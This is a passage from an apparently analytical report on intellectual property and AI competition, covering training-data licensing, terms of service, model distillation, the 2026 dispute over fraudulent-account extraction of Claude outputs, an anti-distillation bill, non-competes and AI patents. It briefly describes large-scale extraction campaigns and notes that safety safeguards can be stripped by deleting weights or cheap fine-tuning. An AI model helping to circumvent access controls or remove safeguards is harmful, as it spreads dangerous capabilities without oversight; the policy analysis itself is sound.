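Newcomers have ways around this. Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation, offers free archives of web pages going back more than a decade. A start-up can also adapt an open-weight model, whose developer has already done the pre-training, for much less than it would cost to train its own. Early copying is a liability too, since the developers that did the most of it face most of the lawsuits. This third kind of entrenchment is real for recent news and discussion, where the archives are thinnest, but weak for older text.

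### Whether licensing can include small developers

Copyright owners argue that developers need a licensing market as much as writers do. If people read AI summaries instead of the original articles, publishers will earn less and commission less new work for models to learn from. Dai and colleagues cite several studies that found that traffic to Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions, fell significantly after ChatGPT appeared. The decline hurts every developer that would have trained on the missing answers.

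Owners also deny that licences must shut out small companies. Most licences are non-exclusive, and some are cheap. The image library Freepik licensed about 200 million pictures for 2 to 4 cents each, a rate at which a start-up could license a million for $20,000 to $40,000. Perplexity, an AI search company much smaller than OpenAI, licensed articles from more than 200 local newspapers owned by Gannett. The music start-ups Suno and Udio signed agreements with Warner Music. British collecting societies are working on a collective licence for AI training, similar to the blanket licences that let radio stations play music without contacting every songwriter. A House of Lords committee urged a "licensing-first" approach in March 2026, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026).

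Suno and Udio are weaker evidence than they seem that start-ups can afford licences, because both built their products first and signed licences only after record companies had sued them. Jurcys and Fenwick quote one of Suno's investors, who said that if the company had started with licences, "I probably wouldn't have invested in it". The start-ups could afford licences once they had customers and funding, but needing them from the start might have prevented the companies from getting that far.

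Matthew Sag, an American law professor who supports fair use for most AI training, argues that licensing fails at the scale of the internet because a language model is trained on billions of pages by millions of owners, many of them hard to identify. Each page contributes so little that finding its owner and agreeing a price would cost more than the page is worth. Book prices would not work at this scale. A book of 100,000 words contains about 133,000 tokens, the fragments of text that models process, so HarperCollins's $5,000 comes to almost 4 cents a token. At that rate, the roughly 15 trillion tokens of public web text that Oderinwale and Kazlauskas mention would cost around $560 billion. Even at a thousandth of that rate, the text would cost $560 million, not counting the cost of finding the owners.

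This argument is persuasive for ordinary web pages but much less so for news archives, music and books, where a publisher or collecting society can license many works at once. If a rule required licences for everything, developers would in practice buy them from large owners and leave other works out, which would benefit large owners and large developers most.

Dai and colleagues add a reason to expect that strict copyright would disappoint creators too. They model a market in which every creator can refuse to sell and bargaining costs nothing, but there is only one AI developer to sell to. Suppose two publishers could each produce an archive worth $40 million to the developer, one for $10 million and the other for $30 million. If the developer has to pay everyone the same price, it can offer $10 million, buy one archive and gain $30 million, or offer $30 million, buy both and gain $20 million.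 It therefore offers $10 million, and the second archive is never produced, although it would be worth more than it cost.

In Dai and colleagues' full model, the creators with the most original work lose the most, because the developer prefers representative material. They propose an intermediary that bargains for all creators and pays more to those whose work is more original. They acknowledge that their model assumes the intermediary has full information and acts faithfully for its members. Competition between developers would also help creators, so publishers have a reason to care whether small developers survive.

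Text may also be losing some of its importance, if Goldstein and Salib are right that progress now depends mainly on practice environments. Spending on data partly supports them. Mercor, which hires lawyers, doctors and other experts to produce training material for several leading developers, was earning about $450 million a year in 2025, nine times what News Corp receives annually from OpenAI. Copyright owned by outsiders hardly affects material that a developer commissions. But developers still depend on other people's text, because reinforcement learning starts with a model that has already learned from trillions of words, and chatbots need current reporting to answer questions about the news.

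### Which developers copyright holds back

Copyright does not meet the second part of the test for entrenchment among the companies closest to the frontier, because it does not hold back rivals that already have computing power and capital. By the British assessment's figures, the global market for AI training data was worth about £2.2 billion in 2024, or about 1 per cent of investment in AI. Amazon can easily afford its licence with the *New York Times*, yet its open-weight model Ergo was about six months behind the frontier in early December 2026. Moonshot trains its models in China, where American copyright owners have little power to stop it. Nothing in the licensing record suggests that either company would catch up if copyright disappeared.

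Many smaller developers adapt existing models to law, music or medicine. This takes relatively little computing power, so the cost of chips does not exclude them, but a lawsuit can. Ross meets both parts of the test. According to the British assessment, the legal risk is especially acute for small and medium-sized firms, which may be unable to afford litigation or compliance. Azoulay and colleagues expect newcomers to be confined to such applications, and copyright could make even that market harder to enter wherever an established company owns the specialist material.

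This judgement depends on how appeals courts treat generative models. On Goldstein and Salib's figures, a leader with $10 billion in revenue now spends $5 billion running its model and $1 billion training it, leaving a profit of $4 billion. A follower with half the customers has $5 billion in revenue and spends $2.5 billion running its model and $1 billion training it, leaving a profit of $1.5 billion. If the courts required licences costing each developer $2.5 billion for every new model, the leader would still make $1.5 billion, but the follower would lose $1 billion. Copyright would then keep a well-funded company away from the frontier, unless it could train its model in Japan and sell it in the United States.

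## Trade secrets, contract terms and the copying of models

Other people and companies own most of the copyright in training data. A developer's own assets are the model's weights, its outputs and the know-how of the developer's staff, and each costs far more to create than to copy. No single intellectual property right covers all three the way a patent covers a drug, so developers protect them with a combination of secrecy, technical controls and contracts.

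### Why copyright and patents fit weights badly

Henderson and Lemley (2025), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, argue that American copyright law probably does not protect a model's weights. Copyright requires a human author. The US Copyright Office will not register a picture or poem that a program made from a short instruction, because the program worked out the details. Similarly, engineers choose the data, model size and settings for training, but an automatic process sets the billions of numbers that make up the weights.

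Copyright also excludes methods of operation, and a model's weights do little except make it operate. The best counter-argument rests on *Apple v. Franklin* (1983), in which a federal appeals court held that copyright covers a program's machine code, although people cannot read it. Henderson and Lemley reply that machine code is a translation of something a programmer wrote, and that weights have no such original.

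A developer could claim instead that its weights are a creative compilation of its training data. But most developers start by copying the web automatically, which takes little creativity. The claim would also hurt developers when authors sue them over training, because it would support the authors' argument that the model contains copies of their books.

Meta asserted copyright after the first Llama model leaked in March 2023. It sent takedown notices to websites that hosted the weights, but gave up as the copies spread and some recipients contested the notices.

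Patents are no better suited to protecting model weights, because they cover new machines, processes and materials, and a list of numbers is none of these. Publishing the weights in a patent application would also give them to every rival in countries where the patent did not apply.

Trade secrecy covers weights as long as they stay private. American law allows people to buy a product and work out how it was made (reverse engineering), but a customer of a closed model receives only its answers.

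### Terms that forbid building a competitor

Developers use contracts to limit what customers may do with the answers their models produce. Henderson and Lemley collected the terms that leading companies published between 2023 and early 2025.

| Developer | What the terms forbade |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Using outputs to develop models that compete with OpenAI |
| Anthropic | Developing competing products or services, including by training models |
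| Google (Gemini) | Developing competing models, or trying to extract the weights or underlying data |
| Microsoft (Copilot) | Using outputs to create, train or improve any other AI service |
| Meta (Llama 2) | Using outputs to improve any other large language model; Meta lifted this ban with Llama 3.1 |

Most of these companies also tell customers that they own the outputs. A customer can therefore own a page of text and still have promised not to train a rival model on it. Contracts also settle who benefits when a model learns from customers' corrections and data. McCabe (2026), in *Shadow Derivatives*, argues that lasting advantage in AI comes mainly from this accumulated learning.

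Henderson and Lemley doubt that courts would enforce the bans on competitors. A user who clicks "I agree" has normally made a contract. But contracts fall under state law, and federal copyright law overrides state-law claims that amount to copyright claims, a rule known as preemption.

Under this rule, the federal appeals court in New York rejected a suit by the website Genius in 2022. Genius had sued Google for copying its transcriptions of song lyrics in breach of the site's terms, but it did not own the songs and was in effect claiming control over copying. An AI developer that sued a customer for training on its outputs would be in much the same position. Judge Alsup, who later decided *Bartz v. Anthropic*, ruled similarly in 2024 when the social network X sued a company that collected and sold public posts. He wrote that X was trying to "entrench its own private copyright system".

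Other appeals courts disagree. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), the federal appeals court in Chicago held that a contract is not equivalent to a copyright, because a contract binds only the people who made it while a copyright binds everyone. A developer's chances of enforcing its contract terms would therefore depend on where it sued.

Courts could also strike the terms down as restraints on competition. Henderson and Lemley compare them to agreements between rivals not to compete, which often violate antitrust law, and note that California voids non-compete agreements. The comparison to non-competes is weaker for business customers than they suggest, because California's Supreme Court held in *Ixchel v. Biogen* (2020) that judges should ask whether a restraint between two businesses is reasonable, rather than void it automatically.

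Even a developer that won in court would have trouble stopping the copying, because people post model outputs online, and a company that trains on a public collection of them has made no promise to the developer. Computer-crime law does not solve this problem. The US Supreme Court held in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) that a person does not break the main hacking statute merely by misusing information they are allowed to access on a computer system.

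Developers also have reason to stay out of court because many of them have collected text from websites whose terms forbid it. A ruling that strengthened terms of service would help the owners of those sites sue developers. When Henderson and Lemley wrote, no developer had sought damages or a court order to enforce its terms. They found only account suspensions and some private threats.

Their doubts apply most strongly to a customer who signs up honestly and trains a rival model on what it bought. They accept that a developer would have a firmer claim against someone who got around its login system. Unenforceable terms can still deter people. A start-up with a legal department, or with investors who read contracts, may obey a term it could defeat in court, because the lawsuit itself could ruin it, as Ross's did. Newman and Sawicki (2026), in *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI*, propose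 that lawmakers void problematic terms and penalise companies that use many unenforceable ones.

### What distillation passes on

Terms against competitors are aimed mainly at distillation. A developer collects questions and a stronger model's answers to them, and trains its own model, called the student, to give the same answers. If *x* is a question and *y*₁, *y*₂, … are the successive tokens of the stronger model's answer, training reduces

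loss = −Σ log *p*(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁ … *y*ₜ₋₁),

where *p* is the probability that the student assigns to each token. If the student gives a token a probability of 10 per cent, that token adds 2.3 to the loss, and at 90 per cent it adds only 0.1. The student therefore becomes more likely to write what the stronger model wrote.

A company that owns the stronger model can also train the student model on the probabilities of every word the stronger model might have written, which carry more information than the chosen word alone. Developers routinely distil their own models this way to make smaller, cheaper versions. A strong model can also grade the student's attempts or write practice problems for it.

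Early experiments suggested that outsiders gained little from distillation. In 2023 Stanford researchers fine-tuned a small Llama model on answers from an OpenAI model and got a chatbot that seemed similar to ChatGPT. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) then reported that human raters found such imitations competitive with ChatGPT, but that on tasks the copied answers did not cover well, the imitations were hardly better than the models they started from. They had learned the style of ChatGPT's answers but little of its knowledge.

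Distillation works better when the answers show the reasoning and the student model is already capable. In its January 2025 report on R1, DeepSeek described training smaller models on about 800,000 examples, mostly R1's worked solutions. One of them, with 32 billion weights, scored 72.6 per cent on a mathematics competition. The same starting model scored 47 per cent when trained instead by reinforcement learning on its own attempts. DeepSeek added that going beyond the best existing models would probably still take stronger pre-training and more reinforcement learning.

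Distillation can give a student model skills that the leading developer produced through expensive reinforcement learning. The leader can keep its training environments secret, but anyone can buy answers from the model trained in them. Distillation does not transfer the leader's weights, training data or methods, and the student's developer still has to pay for pre-training.

Buying those answers costs far less than training a leading model. As a rough illustration, if 16 million answers averaged 2,000 tokens each, they would cost $480,000 at $15 per million tokens, the price of output from Anthropic's mid-range models in 2025. Goldstein and Salib estimate that training a leading model costs $1 billion. Distillation lowers a follower's costs but does not eliminate them, and it cannot completely close the gap with the leader because a follower can start copying only after the leader has released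 its model.

### The dispute of 2026

On 12 February 2026 OpenAI complained to the House of Representatives' select committee on China that DeepSeek was using distillation to free-ride on American models. On 23 February Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, which Anthropic does not sell access to in China.

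| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | More than 13 million | Coding by agents, use of software tools |
| Moonshot | More than 3.4 million | Agents, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision |
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers for reinforcement learning, rewriting answers on politically sensitive subjects |

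Anthropic was watching MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

The US government responded on 23 April with a memorandum, NSTM-4, from the White House science office, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. The office's director, Michael Kratsios, wrote that the government had information about "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" by foreign groups based mainly in China to distil American frontier models. He promised that the government would share information with American developers and "explore" ways of holding the culprits accountable. The next day the State Department reportedly told diplomats to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax.

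Moonshot revived the argument in July when it unveiled Kimi K3. Fedasiuk (2026) wrote in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* that the release had packed a year's worth of unresolved policy debate into a single news cycle.

### Theft, ordinary learning, or a small effect

Anthropic and its supporters in government regard these campaigns as theft that also affects safety. They argue that distilled models keep the original's dangerous abilities but lose safeguards such as refusals to help with biological weapons. In a joint report in November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models.

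The evidence that campaigns took place is fairly good. Anthropic matched account data to named researchers at DeepSeek and to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and says that other companies saw the same actors on their own systems. But Anthropic has published its conclusions, not the underlying records, and the government's information is also private.

The argument about safeguards is weaker than it looks. Anthropic says that distilled models are "unlikely" to keep them, but reports no test of this. Safeguards are also easy to remove from any model whose weights are public, including American ones. Henderson and Lemley cite experiments in which researchers disabled a model's safeguards by deleting 3 per cent of its weights, and removed ChatGPT's for less than a dollar through OpenAI's own customisation service. Distillation still spreads dangerous abilities more widely.

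Critics point out that the developers making these accusations trained on other people's writing without permission and defend this as fair use, yet forbid rivals to train on their outputs. Henderson and Lemley call this "a certain hypocrisy". Fortune (2026) compared Anthropic's accusation with standard industry practice. Researchers also routinely publish collections of model outputs for others to train on. In 2023 Google denied a press report that it had trained its Bard chatbot on ChatGPT's answers.

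This argument shows that distillation is a normal technique, which Anthropic concedes, but it does not excuse fraudulent accounts. A company that buys a second-hand book and scans it, as *Bartz* allows, has at least bought the book from someone entitled to sell it. The critics have a stronger case against the terms of service, which forbid even a customer who pays full price under its own name from using the service to train a rival model.

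Sceptics doubt that distillation explains much of Chinese companies' progress. Just Security supports sanctions, but concedes that the public record does not show how central distillation is to any particular developer. DeepSeek, the best known of the three, accounts for less than 1 per cent of the exchanges that Anthropic counted. If all 16 million exchanges averaged 2,000 tokens each, they would total 32 billion tokens, about 0.2 per cent of the roughly 15 trillion tokens of public web text.

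The effect could still be large despite these comparisons, because the last stages of training need far less data than pre-training. DeepSeek fine-tuned its small R1 models on about 800,000 examples, so 150,000 well-chosen ones could matter, and 3.4 million could matter a great deal.

The only public estimate of distillation's overall effect comes from Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security policy. Seth (2026) reports in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* that in July Chhabra put the American lead over Chinese developers at six to nine months and said it could have been 12 to 18 months without distillation. Chhabra also said that Anthropic was closing millions of accounts involved in distillation each week.

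Chhabra's estimate implies that distillation halved the lead, but he gave no method for it, and Anthropic benefits from tighter controls on its Chinese rivals. By Raschka's measure, Meta's Llama 3.1 was only 71 days behind in 2024, so a follower can get close without being accused of fraud. But Meta had far more chips than Moonshot does. Distillation and better training methods may both help Moonshot make up for the shortage, and no public evidence separates their effects.

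### The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act

Two members of the U.S. House of Representatives introduced the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, a bill against distillation, on 15 April 2026. As introduced, the bill would have the State and Commerce Departments lead an assessment of which foreign companies had carried out a "model extraction attack". Officials would then consider adding those companies to the Entity List, which bars American firms from supplying listed foreign organisations without a licence. The president could also freeze the companies' American assets.

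The broad definition of an attack covers unauthorised querying to train or improve another model, if the querying gets around access controls, uses false credentials or merely violates terms of service that forbid such training. A developer could therefore change what counts as an attack by rewriting its terms. Courts might refuse to enforce those terms in a private lawsuit, but breaking them could still expose a foreign company to sanctions.

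Maldonado, in *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, supports the bill but objects to this reliance on private contracts. She would limit the bill to deliberate account fraud combined with systematic extraction, explicitly protect academic and security research, and require the government to publish a summary of its evidence against each company it names.

The bill covers only foreign companies, whether or not they are Chinese. Its definition of an "entity of concern" includes any foreign person who attempts an extraction attack, so a French start-up or a Canadian university could qualify. An American company that did the same would face only a possible lawsuit for breach of contract.

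Accounts differ on whether the House has passed H.R. 8283. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously on 22 April, and the Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) estimated on 28 May that carrying it out would require $35 million in spending through 2031. These documents record a committee vote but no vote by the full House. The bill was not yet law in mid-November, when Hansen's *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (2026) was still calling for its passage.

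Part of the confusion may come from the annual defence bill, because Just Security expected Congress might attach the model-theft measure to it. The full House had passed its version of the bill by mid-October, while the Senate's had cleared only a committee (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). Even if the House version contains the measure, the Senate would still have to agree to it.

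Johnson (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, reported in October on a milder proposal in Congress for the government's standards agency to help developers defend themselves. Developers have also been acting on their own. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reported that Anthropic introduced new limits that month on how users can extract Claude's reasoning, and that the government had not yet put any Chinese developer on the Entity List over distillation.

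Joint defences against distillation raise a competition problem. Just Security reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have shared little information about it because they are unsure what antitrust law allows, and it calls for official guidance. Exchanging technical signs of fraud is probably harmless, but if the companies agreed on which customers to refuse, they could shut out a legitimate newcomer.

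### Knowledge that leaves with people

Engineers carry know-how from one developer to another without copying anything. The law lets an employee take her general skill to a new job, but not her former employer's trade secrets. The two are hard to separate when the secret is that a certain training method fails, because she cannot unlearn it when she changes jobs.

Employers win trade secret cases most easily when someone has copied files. Waymo, Google's sister company for driverless cars, sued Uber in 2017 over thousands of files that an engineer had downloaded before leaving. Uber settled the next year for shares worth about $245 million. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing secrets about Google's AI supercomputers while he was setting up a company in China.

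A trade secret case based only on hiring is much harder to win. xAI sued OpenAI in September 2025, alleging that OpenAI had recruited its engineers to obtain secrets about the Grok models and xAI's data centres. In February 2026 a federal judge in San Francisco dismissed the complaint because xAI had not adequately alleged that OpenAI itself acquired or used the secrets, but allowed xAI to file a new one.

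Many employers avoid this problem with a non-compete clause, in which an employee promises not to work for a rival for a year or two after leaving. California, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have their headquarters, refuses to enforce such clauses. Its courts also refuse to block an employee from taking a new job on the grounds that she would inevitably use her old employer's secrets there. Britain enforces reasonable non-competes, and in 2025 *Business Insider* reported that Google DeepMind had kept some departing staff in London idle on full pay for up to a year.

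The legal scholar Ronald Gilson argued in 1999 that California's ban on non-compete agreements helped Silicon Valley overtake the technology companies around Boston, because engineers could move quickly and take ideas with them. The two regions differ in many other ways, so economists have studied changes in the law within a single state. Michigan repealed its ban on non-competes in 1985, apparently by accident. Marx, Strumsky and Fleming (2009) found that inventors there became about 8 per cent less likely to change jobs, compared with inventors in states that kept their bans. The drop was about twice as large for inventors with narrow technical skills, whom frontier AI researchers probably resemble.

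Samila and Sorenson (2011) compared American cities between 1993 and 2002 and found that extra venture capital produced more start-ups, patents and jobs in states that restricted non-competes than in other states. Jeffers (2024) found that fewer new companies entered knowledge-intensive industries after states strengthened enforcement, although established companies invested more. Starr, Balasubramanian and Sakakibara (2018) found that spin-offs founded under strict enforcement were larger and survived longer. Non-competes may therefore discourage mainly the weaker start-ups, which matters in an industry where only well-funded newcomers have a chance.

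Frontier AI fits the general pattern. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021, and xAI hired its founding team from companies including Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Such founders can also attract the capital a newcomer lacks. In 2025 investors put $2 billion into Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief, before it had a product. An enforceable non-compete might have made these founders wait a year, in a field where followers trail the leaders by only a few months.

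Staff mobility also helps large companies absorb small ones. In 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of the start-up Inflection AI, including two of its founders, and paid about $650 million, largely to license its models. Mobility has probably still reduced concentration, because two of the companies now at or near the frontier were started by people who left older developers.

### Whom an anti-distillation law would slow

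Restrictions on distillation meet the first part of the test for entrenchment, because a ban on copying from stronger models hinders followers much more than leaders. In practice, the burden falls on followers who obey the restrictions. American companies such as Amazon can be sued at home and have reputations with customers to protect, while a developer in China has less to fear from an American court. Ergo lags further behind than Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is consistent with that difference but may have other causes.

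The model-theft bill would shift some of the burden to Chinese developers. If they lost access only to American models' answers, the open-weight lag would probably grow by weeks or a few months. They could still learn from published research, one another's open-weight models and outputs that other people have posted. Just Security cites an analysis finding that a few Chinese companies pass extracted capabilities on to others through open releases, which sanctions against individual companies cannot easily stop.

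The penalties could matter more than the ban, because being put on the Entity List would make it harder for a Chinese developer to obtain chips and rent American computing power. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to 12 or more if it loses access to overseas computing power.

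A longer interval increases the lag even if each new model is as close to the frontier as before. Between releases, the lag that Raschka measures grows by one day every day. If it is *L* at launch and the developer releases a model every *T* days, the average lag is

*L* + *T*/2.

Given Kimi's 64-day lag at launch, a release every six months makes the average lag about 155 days. A release every 12 months makes it about 247 days, three months longer. Smaller updates between releases would reduce both figures, and another Chinese developer might take Moonshot's place. But a sanction that cut off computing power would affect the lag much more reliably than one that cut off Claude's answers.

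American companies that use open-weight models would bear part of this cost. The House Homeland Security Committee found that Chinese models are already widely used across the American economy, and that the United States has no open-weight model as good at the same price. If Kimi had not existed in early December, the best open-weight model would probably have been another Chinese one. Without any Chinese models, users would have had to rely on Ergo, which was 84 days further behind. Start-ups that adapt open-weight models would lose the most, since they cannot afford to train their own. The closed developers would face weaker competition for the same customers.

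A narrower law could avoid some of this. If Congress adopted Maldonado's definition, it would punish fraud and leave ordinary customers alone. If it also voided the terms that stop paying customers from training competing models, American companies behind the leaders could legally train on the leading models' outputs, as their Chinese rivals are accused of doing through fraudulent accounts. Leading developers would then probably raise their prices, hide more of their models' reasoning or release their best models later. Later releases would affect how they race.

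## Patents on AI methods and on inventions made with AI

Secrecy and contracts do not stop a rival who works out a training method independently, but a patent does. Patents could concentrate power over AI in two ways. A developer might patent a method that everybody needs to build a leading model, and use the patent to keep others from the frontier. It might also patent the drugs, materials and chip designs that its models help to invent. Those patents would not stop others from building models, but they would make being at the frontier more profitable and give a few companies control over more of the inventions made with AI.

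### Which training methods qualify for a patent

Training a model is a long calculation, and American law does not allow patents on mathematics alone. Since the *Alice* ruling, running an abstract idea on an ordinary computer has not made it patentable. Two decisions in 2025 applied these rules to machine learning.

Recentive Analytics sued the broadcaster Fox over four patents on using machine learning to schedule live events and to choose which television programmes to show in which cities. In April 2025 the Federal Circuit held the patents invalid because they only applied "generic machine learning to new data environments", as quoted in Mintz's *Recentive Analytics v. Fox* (2025). Recentive had pointed out that its models kept retraining as new data arrived. The court replied that repeated training is part of all machine learning, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Federal Circuit*. But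 it accepted that machine learning "may lead to patent-eligible improvements in technology", a passage that Winston & Strawn's *Recentive Analytics v. Fox* (2025) highlights.

*Ex parte Desjardins* concerned such an improvement. Google DeepMind had applied in January 2019 for a patent on a way to teach a model a new task without making it forget an old one. After training on the old task, the method measures how much each weight matters to it, and then discourages changes to the important ones. In a version that DeepMind researchers published in 2017, training on the new task reduces

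loss = *L*(*θ*) + Σ (*λ*/2) *F*ᵢ (*θ*ᵢ − *θ*ᵢ\*)²,

where *L* is the error on the new task, *θ*ᵢ is the current value of weight *i*, *θ*ᵢ\* is its value after the old task, *F*ᵢ is its importance to the old task, and *λ* sets how strongly to protect the old skill. A weight with *F*ᵢ near zero can change freely.

The appeal board of the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) had treated this as only mathematics. In September 2025, when the application was more than six years old, a panel led by the office's new director, John Squires, disagreed because the method improves how the model itself works. Squires then made the decision binding on examiners and the board, according to USPTO's *PTAB designates as precedential an Appeals Review Panel decision* (2025). DeepMind still did not get its patent, because the panel left in place a separate finding that the method was obvious, as Barnes & Thornburg's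 *New Eyes on AI* notes.

The USPTO's decisions do not bind the courts, so a patent that examiners grant under *Desjardins* can still be held invalid when its owner sues. The line between the two decisions also favours developers that improve the models themselves, most of which are well funded. They can now expect to qualify for patents, while a start-up that applies an existing model to a new field risks having its patents held invalid, as Recentive's were.

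### Who holds AI patents

The World Intellectual Property Organization, a United Nations agency, counted about 54,000 generative-AI inventions in patent filings published between 2014 and 2023. The table gives the five leading countries and the five leading organisations.

| Country | Inventions | Organisation | Inventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 38,210 | Tencent | 2,074 |
| United States | 6,276 | Ping An, an insurer | 1,564 |
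| South Korea | 4,155 | Baidu | 1,234 |
| Japan | 3,409 | Chinese Academy of Sciences | 607 |
| India | 1,350 | IBM | 601 |

Google's parent company, Alphabet, ranked eighth with 443, and Microsoft ranked tenth with 377. These figures count filings, many of which will never become patents. Chinese applicants also file mostly in China, and patents granted there cannot be used to stop anyone from selling a model in America.

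The other leading developers began patenting late. OpenAI's founders wrote in 2015 that "our patents (if any) will be shared with the world". Mondaq's *Content Generating AI* quotes this promise and found no OpenAI patents soon after ChatGPT appeared. Eleven OpenAI patents and applications were published in 2024, according to IPKat's *OpenAI's large language model (LLM) patents* (2024), and the company had asked for accelerated examination. Lumenci's *Anthropic Patent Portfolio Analysis* (2025) counted 61 Anthropic patents in September 2025, mainly in networking, software and computer systems. Ping An has far more patents than either company but is not far ahead of them in frontier AI.

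### Why Google has not enforced its transformer patents

Google has the most obvious candidate for a blocking patent. It filed its first application on the transformer on 23 May 2017, about three weeks before its researchers published the design. The original transformer has an encoder, which reads the input, and a decoder, which writes the output. Most chatbots use only a decoder, but Google has a patent for that too, issued in January 2023 (Patent Leaderboard, *Issued Patents All Time*). It has kept adding to the family. Google (2018) applied for a Canadian patent, which it received in 2023 and which should last until 2038, and *Attention-Based Sequence Transduction Neural Networks* (Shazeer, Gomez and colleagues, 2024) is another American application. Google has not used Canada's register to offer the Canadian patent for licence or give it to the public.

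OpenAI would find it hard to deny using transformers, since the T in GPT stands for "transformer". But Google has not publicly sued anyone over its transformer patents. It has several plausible reasons not to, though outsiders can only infer which ones matter.

The simplest explanation is fear of a countersuit. OpenAI had no patents of its own when it released ChatGPT, but its main backer, Microsoft, had tens of thousands. The patents might also fail in court. A challenger could argue that they cover an abstract idea, or point to earlier research on attention, the technique of weighing how relevant each word is to the others. Losing would destroy the patents' value as a deterrent. Newer models may also not infringe, because infringement depends on the exact wording of the claims and developers have changed many details of the design since 2017.

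Google weakened its patent position by releasing a working transformer in 2017 and its BERT language model in 2018 under the Apache 2.0 licence, which gives users of that code a free patent licence. Developers who wrote their own version from the research paper do not get that protection, but a court might sympathise with them. Suing rivals would also be awkward for Google because an American judge found in 2024 that it had illegally monopolised internet search.

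Most of these reasons depend on Google having a large business to protect. A developer that failed and sold its patents would have no such reason for restraint, and neither would a patent-holding company that bought them. Nortel's bankruptcy, for example, put a large collection of telecom patents on the market.

In *Our approach to patents* (2025), first published in 2024, OpenAI pledges to use its patents only defensively. The pledge does not protect anyone who threatens or brings a claim against OpenAI, helps someone else to do so, or engages in "activities that harm us or our users". MBHB's *OpenAI's patent licensing "promise" is not what it seems* (2024) argues that these exceptions are too broad for the pledge to mean much. OpenAI could, for instance, say that a competitor who wins its customers is harming it. *OpenAI's patent pledge*, an academic analysis, adds that the pledge's duration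 is unclear, so others cannot safely rely on it. The vaccine maker Moderna pledged in 2020 not to enforce its Covid-19 patents during the pandemic, and sued Pfizer over them in 2022. A licence like Apache 2.0 is a much firmer commitment than such a pledge.

### The human inventor

Patents on what AI discovers raise the question of whether an AI can be an inventor. Stephen Thaler, an American computer scientist, named his AI system, DABUS, as the sole inventor on patent applications for a food container and a flashing emergency light. In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022) the Federal Circuit held that an inventor must be a human being, because the Patent Act calls the inventor an "individual". Britain's Supreme Court reached the same result in 2023.

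Thaler said that no person had invented the two products, so the court did not have to decide what happens when a person and a model work together. In February 2024 the USPTO adapted a test for joint inventors to such cases, asking whether the person had contributed significantly. The USPTO's *Revised inventorship guidance for AI-assisted inventions* withdrew that approach in November 2025. The office now treats AI as a tool and applies the same standard, conception, to every invention. A person must have formed an idea of the complete invention so definite that making it takes only ordinary skill. Mondaq's *USPTO Publishes New Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* advises applicants to check that a person conceived every claimed element.

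Rich and Borella (2025) describe the change as a shift in emphasis. The case law is the same, but the patent office is encouraging examiners to grant patents more readily.

A project at Divergence Labs, which is developing a treatment for food allergies, shows how hard the standard could be to apply. According to 龙, in *Anthropic全面杀入AI制药！收购“一人药企”，联手6大巨头，最新研发进度曝光*, Anthropic's Claude turned the company's goals into a detailed plan and generated about 35,000 antibody designs almost autonomously in about a month. Early screening found 20 that could pull IgE, the molecule that sets off allergic reactions, away from immune cells, and three of them worked better than the standard drug. The scientists chose the goal and found out which designs worked, but probably none of them had those three molecules in mind beforehand. American courts have sometimes held that in unpredictable fields an inventor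 conceives a molecule only when the experiment succeeds. That rule might make the scientists who ran the screening the inventors, though it is unclear whether courts would extend it to a molecule that a model designed.

Examiners normally accept the inventors that an applicant names, so the question of whether a human conceived the invention will mostly come up when someone challenges a valuable patent. A generic drug maker could ask the court for the patent holder's records of its exchanges with the model. The risk of losing a patent is highest for developers whose agents work with little supervision, because nobody can own a patent on a result that no human conceived.

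### Results that nobody can patent

Some discoveries cannot be patented, whoever makes them. The US Supreme Court held in 1972 that a method for converting numbers from one format to another was unpatentable mathematics, and in 2013 that isolating a human gene does not make it patentable.

| Result of AI research | Patent in the United States | Other control |
|---|---|---|
| Theorem or proof | No | Copyright in the wording, if a person wrote it |
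| New algorithm | Only if tied to a technical improvement | Secrecy, if it runs on the owner's computers |
| Enzyme found in nature | No | Control of samples and data until others find it |
| Engineered enzyme, or a way of using one to edit cells | Yes, with a human inventor | Secrecy until publication |
| New drug molecule | Yes, with a human inventor | Regulatory exclusivity after approval |

A developer whose model proves a famous theorem therefore gains prestige and customers but no power to charge anyone who uses the theorem. The enzyme rows matter for Anthropic, which said in September 2026 that Claude had helped to discover an enzyme system similar to CRISPR, the gene-editing tool. *OpenAI has acquired Orchestra Bio* (Mills, 2026) reports that some scientists thought the finding overblown. Even if the system proves important, Anthropic could patent only engineered versions or particular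 uses of it, much as universities did with CRISPR.

### Discoveries made before a model's release

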